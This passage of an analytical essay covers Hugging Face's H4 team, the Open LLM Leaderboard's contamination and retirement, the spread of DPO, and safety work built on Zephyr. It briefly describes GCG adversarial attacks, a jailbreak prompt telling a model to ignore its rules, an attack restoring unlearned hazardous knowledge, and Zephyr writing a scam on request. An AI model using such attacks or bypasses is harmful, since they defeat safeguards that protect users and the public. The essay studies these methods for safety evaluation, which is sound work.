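| Following exact instructions | – | IFEval |
| Resistance to common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | – |
| Harmful behaviour | – | – |

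The first version also included DROP, a reading test. The maintainers removed it after finding that the scoring software cut answers off at the first full stop, even when it was a decimal point.

TruthfulQA came closest to a safety test, but it measured whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a model can avoid those and still write a convincing scam. The leaderboard's second version dropped it without adding another test of truthfulness or safety. Both versions ranked models by their average score, so safety training could not directly improve a model's rank, and could lower it if the training reduced its benchmark scores.

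Money partly explains the choice of tests. The leaderboard ran on spare capacity in Hugging Face's research cluster, and any other job could interrupt it. A seven-billion-parameter model took about two hours to evaluate and a 70-billion-parameter model about 20, on hardware that rents for around $100 an hour. Multiple-choice answers are cheap to score, whereas deciding whether free text is harmful takes a person or another model. The best automatic judge that Vidgen and colleagues tried, a prompt for GPT-4, was right 89% of the time. Still, Fourrier thought safety was well defined enough to measure. She told Latent Space that members of the public could do red teaming together, because whether an answer is toxic is a yes-or-no question.

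### SemiAnalysis against Lambert

Patel and Nishball published their criticism in August 2023, two months before Zephyr-β was released. They argued that startups and open-source researchers with few GPUs were wasting their time using large models to fine-tune small ones for tests that rewarded style over accuracy. They said Hugging Face's leaderboards were misleading the open-source movement into making "a bunch of models that are useless for real usage". Patel repeated the criticism in an interview with the business newsletter Stratechery, saying people were fine-tuning on the answers to TruthfulQA and then announcing that they had matched GPT-4. He wanted Hugging Face to adopt much better tests or take the leaderboards down.

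Nathan Lambert replied in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* and said he was biased because he had worked on the project. He saw some truth in the criticism but thought the leaderboard was mainly valuable for helping people find models. Few people will try a model with almost no downloads from an unknown developer, and small startups cannot easily pay for the evaluations that would make their models known. Lambert also noted that Hugging Face published all the evaluation data and let users report suspicious results. Some users plotted MMLU scores against model size to look for outliers. He added that companies with closed models also gamed benchmarks, which made independent testing more valuable.

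Much of the disagreement was about how people read the rankings. Lambert believed practical users would pick a base model from the list and test it on their own tasks. Patel worried about people who took a high rank at face value. A reader who commented on Lambert's article had the impression that more people used leaderboards badly than well. The startups' thank-you messages also support Patel, since they suggest some investors relied on the ranking.

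### Contaminated tests and merged models

Hugging Face confirmed in 2024 that Patel was right about contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in training data. Some fine-tuning datasets contained material from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, so scores on those tests no longer showed a model's general ability.

UltraFeedback, H4's own preference data, contained 811 of the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA test. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), the dataset's creators searched for overlaps with AlpacaEval and two other test sets and removed the 48 they found. They did not check other tests thoroughly, and advised researchers to do so before using the data. Other developers then trained models on H4's version. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, on Hugging Face's site, YodelJudo asked the makers of one such model whether they had filtered out the test questions, and pointed them to cleaned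 versions from Ai2 and Argilla.

The contamination may have raised scores less than critics feared. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone, its truthfulness score fell from 56.6 to 55.7. Training instead on about 21,000 prompts from Flan V2, an unrelated collection of tasks, raised it to 62.4. But 811 examples may be too few to change a model much, so the experiment does not rule out that contamination inflated Zephyr's TruthfulQA score.

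Developers also climbed the rankings by merging, or combining the weights of several trained models into one. Some of the top entries came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. The maintainers found these models fascinating but noted that the community mostly used new base models and a few high-quality chat models. A merged model can also inherit contamination from any of the models it was built from, and the source is hard to trace when there are many.

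The maintainers struggled to police this. Fourrier opened a public thread on Hugging Face about ways to detect contamination, but later told users that the team had paused the discussions while it released its own evaluation software. Users could report cheating, as Lambert had said, and the team had begun to flag merged models, but it was "stretched quite thin".

### Redesign and retirement

The maintainers replaced all the benchmarks in June 2024. They cited contamination, errors in the old tests, and models' human-level scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. One of the new tests, GPQA, could only be accessed with an account, which kept web crawlers from copying the questions into training data. Users could now vote on which models to evaluate first, and a "maintainer's choice" label marked models that the community and Hugging Face staff had picked as useful.

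The maintainers also changed how they averaged the results. If random guessing earns a score of *b* on a test, a model's raw score *s* becomes

$$s'=100\times\frac{s-b}{100-b}$$

On a test with four choices per question, where guessing earns 25, a raw score of 40 becomes 20. Under the old method, a model could gain many points on a multiple-choice test by guessing.

Some models moved as many as 50 places. A few that had done well on GSM8K scored almost zero on the hard MATH questions. Hugging Face also found that chat models sometimes did considerably worse on MATH than their base models, apparently because chat training had made them too wordy. These results support Patel and Nishball's complaint that developers were rewarding style. Hugging Face was also now doing what Patel had asked for, about nine months after Lambert's reply.

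Scoring problems continued. According to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because the software had rejected correct MATH answers for their formatting. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

Fourrier had expected to follow the second version with a third. Instead, on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead", and recommended a list of specialised leaderboards run by other groups. burtenshaw argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. One user replied angrily that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their models with those of large companies, a service close to the one Lambert had defended. By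 then the maintainers had evaluated over 11,000 models, according to *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team. Hugging Face still hosts the first version's results in its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*.

### H4's share of the responsibility

H4 ran the leaderboard only until Fourrier and Habib's evaluation team took over, within weeks of the public launch. That team handled the leaderboard's growth, contamination and redesign. The two teams overlapped, however. Fourrier and Habib both signed the Zephyr paper as members of "The H4 Team", and Tunstall helped choose the benchmarks for the second version. H4 is therefore mostly responsible for starting the ranking without a safety test, and shares responsibility for the second version's lack of one. It is much less responsible for how the leaderboard dealt with cheating.

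## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

People who agree on everything H4 released could still disagree about whether H4 caused the spread of DPO, whether training a model to be helpful also serves safety research, and whether developers used the safety recipe H4 published after Zephyr.

### Credit for the spread of DPO

H4 turned UltraFeedback's scores into preference pairs, found settings that made DPO work, and published the code, though it invented neither DPO nor UltraFeedback. Crediting H4 with opening the field, or blaming it for spreading capability tuning, requires evidence that this work mattered and that nobody else was about to do it. If DPO would have spread just as fast without H4, the team deserves little credit or blame.

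Ivison and colleagues acknowledged H4's influence most clearly in their Tülu 2 paper, writing that "we follow the Zephyr-Beta approach" and calling the low learning rate necessary for stable and effective training. Zephyr's settings did not reproduce all of its gains. DPO raised the seven-billion-parameter Tülu 2's AlpacaEval score from 73.9% to 85.1% but left its MT-Bench score at about 6.3, a full point below Zephyr's. MT-Bench scores improved clearly only in the larger models.

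Others built directly on H4's work. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, offers a free DPO notebook that "replicates Zephyr". According to repository statistics on Ecosyste.ms' *alignment-handbook* page, 454 GitHub users had made their own copies of H4's handbook and 29 people had contributed to it.

The timing is less favourable to H4. Cui and colleagues published their UltraFeedback paper only in October 2023, the month Zephyr-β came out. In the months after the DPO paper, developers may therefore have been waiting for good data as much as for good settings. Anthropic's older HH-RLHF preferences were already available, and StableVicuna's developers had used them in April 2023, but DPO on that dataset later improved Tülu 2 much less than DPO on UltraFeedback did.

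Lambert calls Zephyr the "first model to make a splash with DPO", so there may have been earlier DPO models that attracted less attention. Other developers were also making progress with preference training. In September 2023, Xwin-LM 70B became the first model to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but its developers published no paper and few details about how they had trained it. Other teams could not copy Xwin-LM the way they copied Zephyr, which is the best argument for crediting H4 with making the method usable.

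Training Mistral 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback separately, each at H4's learning rate and at a more conventional one, could separate the two explanations. If UltraFeedback gave good results at either rate, most of the credit would belong to Cui and colleagues. On the present evidence, H4 probably brought the spread of DPO forward by some months. DPO was simple to implement and UltraFeedback was public, so another team would probably have combined them before long.

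### Responsibility for thin safety content

Other developers removed caution from training data before H4 did. In April 2023, six months before Zephyr, a developer released WizardLM-7B-Uncensored. Lambert explains in his slides that developers of such models deleted training answers containing phrases such as "as a language model" or "Sorry". He also describes a backlash against Llama 2-Chat, whose safety training led it to refuse some harmless requests. Mistral AI still tells developers in *Model weights* that its open models "are not tuned for safety", so that users can set their own moderation. Open developers therefore commonly included little safety content, some deliberately.

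The DPO settings that others copied from H4 were probably not the main cause of Zephyr's unsafe answers either. Ivison and colleagues tested models on ToxiGen, which measures how often a model writes toxic text:

| Model | Toxic answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 64.0 |
| Tülu 2 7B, before DPO | 7.0 |
| Tülu 2 7B, after DPO | 0.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.0 |

Tülu 2 went through the same DPO procedure as Zephyr and became less toxic. It started from a different base model and different SFT data, which included many unfiltered ChatGPT conversations but no dataset made specifically for safety. It probably learned some of ChatGPT's caution from those conversations, whereas H4 had filtered that caution out of UltraChat. The evidence therefore supports critics' objections to H4's filtered SFT data more than their objections to the spread of DPO.

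### Alignment tests and general capability

If training for helpfulness also makes models safer, H4 advanced safety even without safety data. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that it does. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as safety progress, and tests which safety benchmarks allow it.

Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They put the models' results on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, into a matrix *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the direction *v* along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. The score of model *i* is

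$$c_i=(Bv)_i$$

This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then measured how closely the rankings by *c* and by training computation matched the ranking on each safety benchmark, with benchmarks scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to score worse.

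| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of chat answers, judged by a model | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Quality of chat answers, judged by users | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attacks written by people | −31.4 | −15.2 |
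| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5 | −91.1 |

MT-Bench correlated with capability more strongly than capability benchmarks correlated with one another, which was 67.5% on average, so Zephyr's high MT-Bench score is poor evidence of safety. About half of the safety benchmarks also correlated closely with capability.

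The study does not show that preference training only adds capability, because the 26 models also differed in size and base model. In a cleaner comparison, using the seven-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, DPO added 11.2 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.3 on MMLU and 0.5 on GSM8K. The training changed how the model answered far more than what it knew. But better answers are not necessarily safer, so this result only partly addresses Ren and colleagues' argument.

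### Safety research that used Zephyr

Helpfulness training could also serve safety by giving researchers a good model to experiment on. Safety researchers began using H4's work within months.

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a standard test of attacks on language models, along with a defence called R2D2. The team started from the Mistral 7B base model and built on Zephyr's code. They kept a pool of attack prompts and continually strengthened them with GCG, an automatic search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. They trained the model to refuse these prompts while running SFT on UltraChat to keep it useful. The training took 16 hours on eight A100 chips, a run many university groups could manage.

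GCG attacks then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2-Chat 7B. The defence helped less against attacks that worked differently from GCG. It also lowered chat quality. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, while H4 had reached 6.64 with SFT on UltraChat alone.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) used the finished Zephyr-7B-β to study unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. The team chose Zephyr because it was among the best open models of its size. They trained it to move its internal activations on hazardous text towards those of a model told it was a novice, while keeping its activations on Wikipedia text the same. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice hazard questions.

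| Test | Zephyr before unlearning | Zephyr after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (%) | 65.5 | 29.3 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (%) | 42.9 | 24.9 |
| MMLU (%) | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.20 |

The model also lost some harmless knowledge of virology and computer security. Lucki and colleagues later concluded that unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes their attack, which brought a model's score on the biology questions back to 64.7%, about the same as its 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights.

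Zephyr has remained a standard model for unlearning research long after better models appeared. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains that using Zephyr allows comparison with earlier teams' published results. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) also report experiments on it.

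These studies support the view that H4 helped safety research, but they don't show that Zephyr's helpfulness training was essential. Mistral 7B had acquired the hazardous knowledge before H4 trained it, and the WMDP team ran the same experiment on another company's model, Yi-34B. Another good chat model could probably have taken Zephyr's place. H4's code contributed more specifically to R2D2 by giving the team a working training procedure to modify. A stricter test would apply the same defences and unlearning methods to one base model with and without preference training. If they worked equally well on both, the helpfulness training would have contributed little.

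### Two meanings of alignment

Part of the dispute comes from the meaning of "alignment". Tunstall told TechCrunch that it broadly meant teaching models to behave according to feedback from people or other AIs. Lambert's 2024 lecture defines it as training a model to mirror what users want. Under either definition, Zephyr was alignment research, and Lambert was right that the field had become easier to enter.

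"Alignment" can mean following the user's intent, but many people also use it to mean avoiding harm. The two meanings conflict when a user wants something harmful. A model aligned with the user's intent writes a scam message on request, as Zephyr did, while a model trained to avoid harm refuses.

H4 used "alignment" in both senses. For Zephyr, it meant following the user's intent. But when the team explained its later safety recipe, it recommended starting with a helpful model that had "no alignment baked in", meaning no safety training. The handbook's introduction says preference training improves both "helpfulness and safety", so a reader could easily assume that one recipe delivered both.

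Separating the two meanings of "alignment research" resolves most of the argument over whether H4 opened it. H4 opened research on following users' intent but did much less for research on avoiding harm. People still disagree about whether the first kind of work leads to the second, and H4's own safety recipe is the best place to look for evidence.

### The Constitutional AI recipe

What a developer puts into post-training strongly affects how safe the model is. Across the models compared in *HarmBench*, size made no consistent difference to how well models in the same family resisted attacks, but some families resisted far better than others. A widely copied recipe with good safety data could therefore have made many models safer.

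H4 published such a recipe in February 2024, in Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). It adapted a technique from Anthropic in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution. The developer writes the principles and does not need people to label harmful answers. H4's version had five steps:

1. Take about 42,600 prompts from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and have Mistral 7B Instruct answer them. H4 chose this model because it was helpful and had few safeguards.
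2. Ask the same model to criticise each answer under one of the principles, for example by explaining whether it was illegal or dangerous.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. H4 included worked examples in the prompt, because small models often failed to notice a problem or added phrases like "sure, here is a revised response".
4. Use half of the results for SFT, with the rewritten answer as the example to imitate. Turn the other half into preference pairs, with the rewritten answer as chosen and the original as rejected.
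5. Train the Mistral 7B base model on UltraChat and the new SFT data, then run DPO on UltraFeedback and the new pairs.

Adding the safety data did not make the model less helpful on MT-Bench, H4's measure of helpfulness. A modest share of the data raised the SFT model's score from about 6.25 to 6.38, perhaps because Mistral 7B Instruct wrote good answers. After DPO, the scores varied more but did not clearly fall.

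H4 tested safety with ten harmful prompts that it had held back from training. It also tried a jailbreak (a prompt telling the model to ignore its rules) and a short safety instruction. H4 also made a second version of the recipe, whose principles told the model to refuse sarcastically in the style of xAI's Grok. The table shows how many of the ten answers avoided harmful content.

| Model | No added prompt | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Jailbreak and safety instruction |
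|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Grok style, SFT only | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Grok style, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The results are promising, but ten prompts are far too few for firm conclusions. The prompts also came from the same collection as the training data, so they do not show how the model would handle other kinds of harmful requests. H4 called the exercise a "vibes based evaluation". The exercise did not test whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests, a common side effect of safety training.

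In the standard version, DPO, the method H4 had done most to popularise, added no measurable safety over SFT alone. It appeared to help the Grok-style model resist the jailbreak, but H4 found that model too snarky and recommended the SFT version.

### Use of the safety recipe

Few people downloaded the models that H4 trained this way. In September 2025, the handbook's page on Hugging Face showed 110 downloads for the Constitutional AI checkpoint and 4,630 for Zephyr's SFT checkpoint. Another copy of the page shows 9 and 6,180 downloads, so the gap was not limited to one month.

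However, the handbook's page lists only the SFT version. H4 published the DPO version separately as Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*. A March 2025 copy of that page shows 66 downloads in the previous month. The model's documentation has "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations, a serious omission for a model meant to demonstrate safety. By comparison, OpenSkyML's *Zephyr-7B*, a collection of links to the Zephyr models, showed 232,000 downloads for Zephyr-7B-β in late 2024.

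The most popular version of the safety models may have been a third party's compressed copy of the sarcastic, Grok-style model. This copy, TensorBlock's *mistral 7b grok GGUF*, had 1,171 downloads in a month. The handbook's count therefore understates interest in the recipe, although some of those users were probably more interested in the model's sarcasm than in its safety.

A checkpoint's downloads also don't count people who used the data or method to train their own models. *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face* (Moodley and Kapros, 2025) describes a course project on how different constitutions affect a model. Moodley and Kapros had one month and four to five hours a week, so they based their training on H4's tutorial. The LessWrong post *contextual constitutional ai* describes another independent project, which used about 6,000 of H4's prompts and small samples of its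 UltraChat and UltraFeedback data. The project used DPO instead of PPO to avoid training a separate preference model.

These two projects are small, but they are good evidence for the view that H4 opened alignment research to outsiders, because in both cases people outside large laboratories used H4's work to study how to make models avoid harm. Comparing the number of models trained on H4's Constitutional AI data with the number trained on UltraChat-200k would show how common this was. For now, the evidence suggests that H4's safety recipe reached some researchers but never came close to Zephyr's popularity.

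H4's later releases did little to change that. The handbook's news list includes no other recipe after February 2024 that was presented mainly as a way to prevent harm.

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) notes that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. This somewhat weakens the case against Zephyr, because developers who fine-tuned a safer version might have lost part of the protection anyway. It also weakens H4's defence that it later released safer models, since they could lose protection in the same way. Developers who want a safe model have to include safety data and tests in their own final round of training, so an easily reused safety recipe matters more than a safe checkpoint. H4 published such a recipe, but kept it separate from the Zephyr recipe that most people copied.
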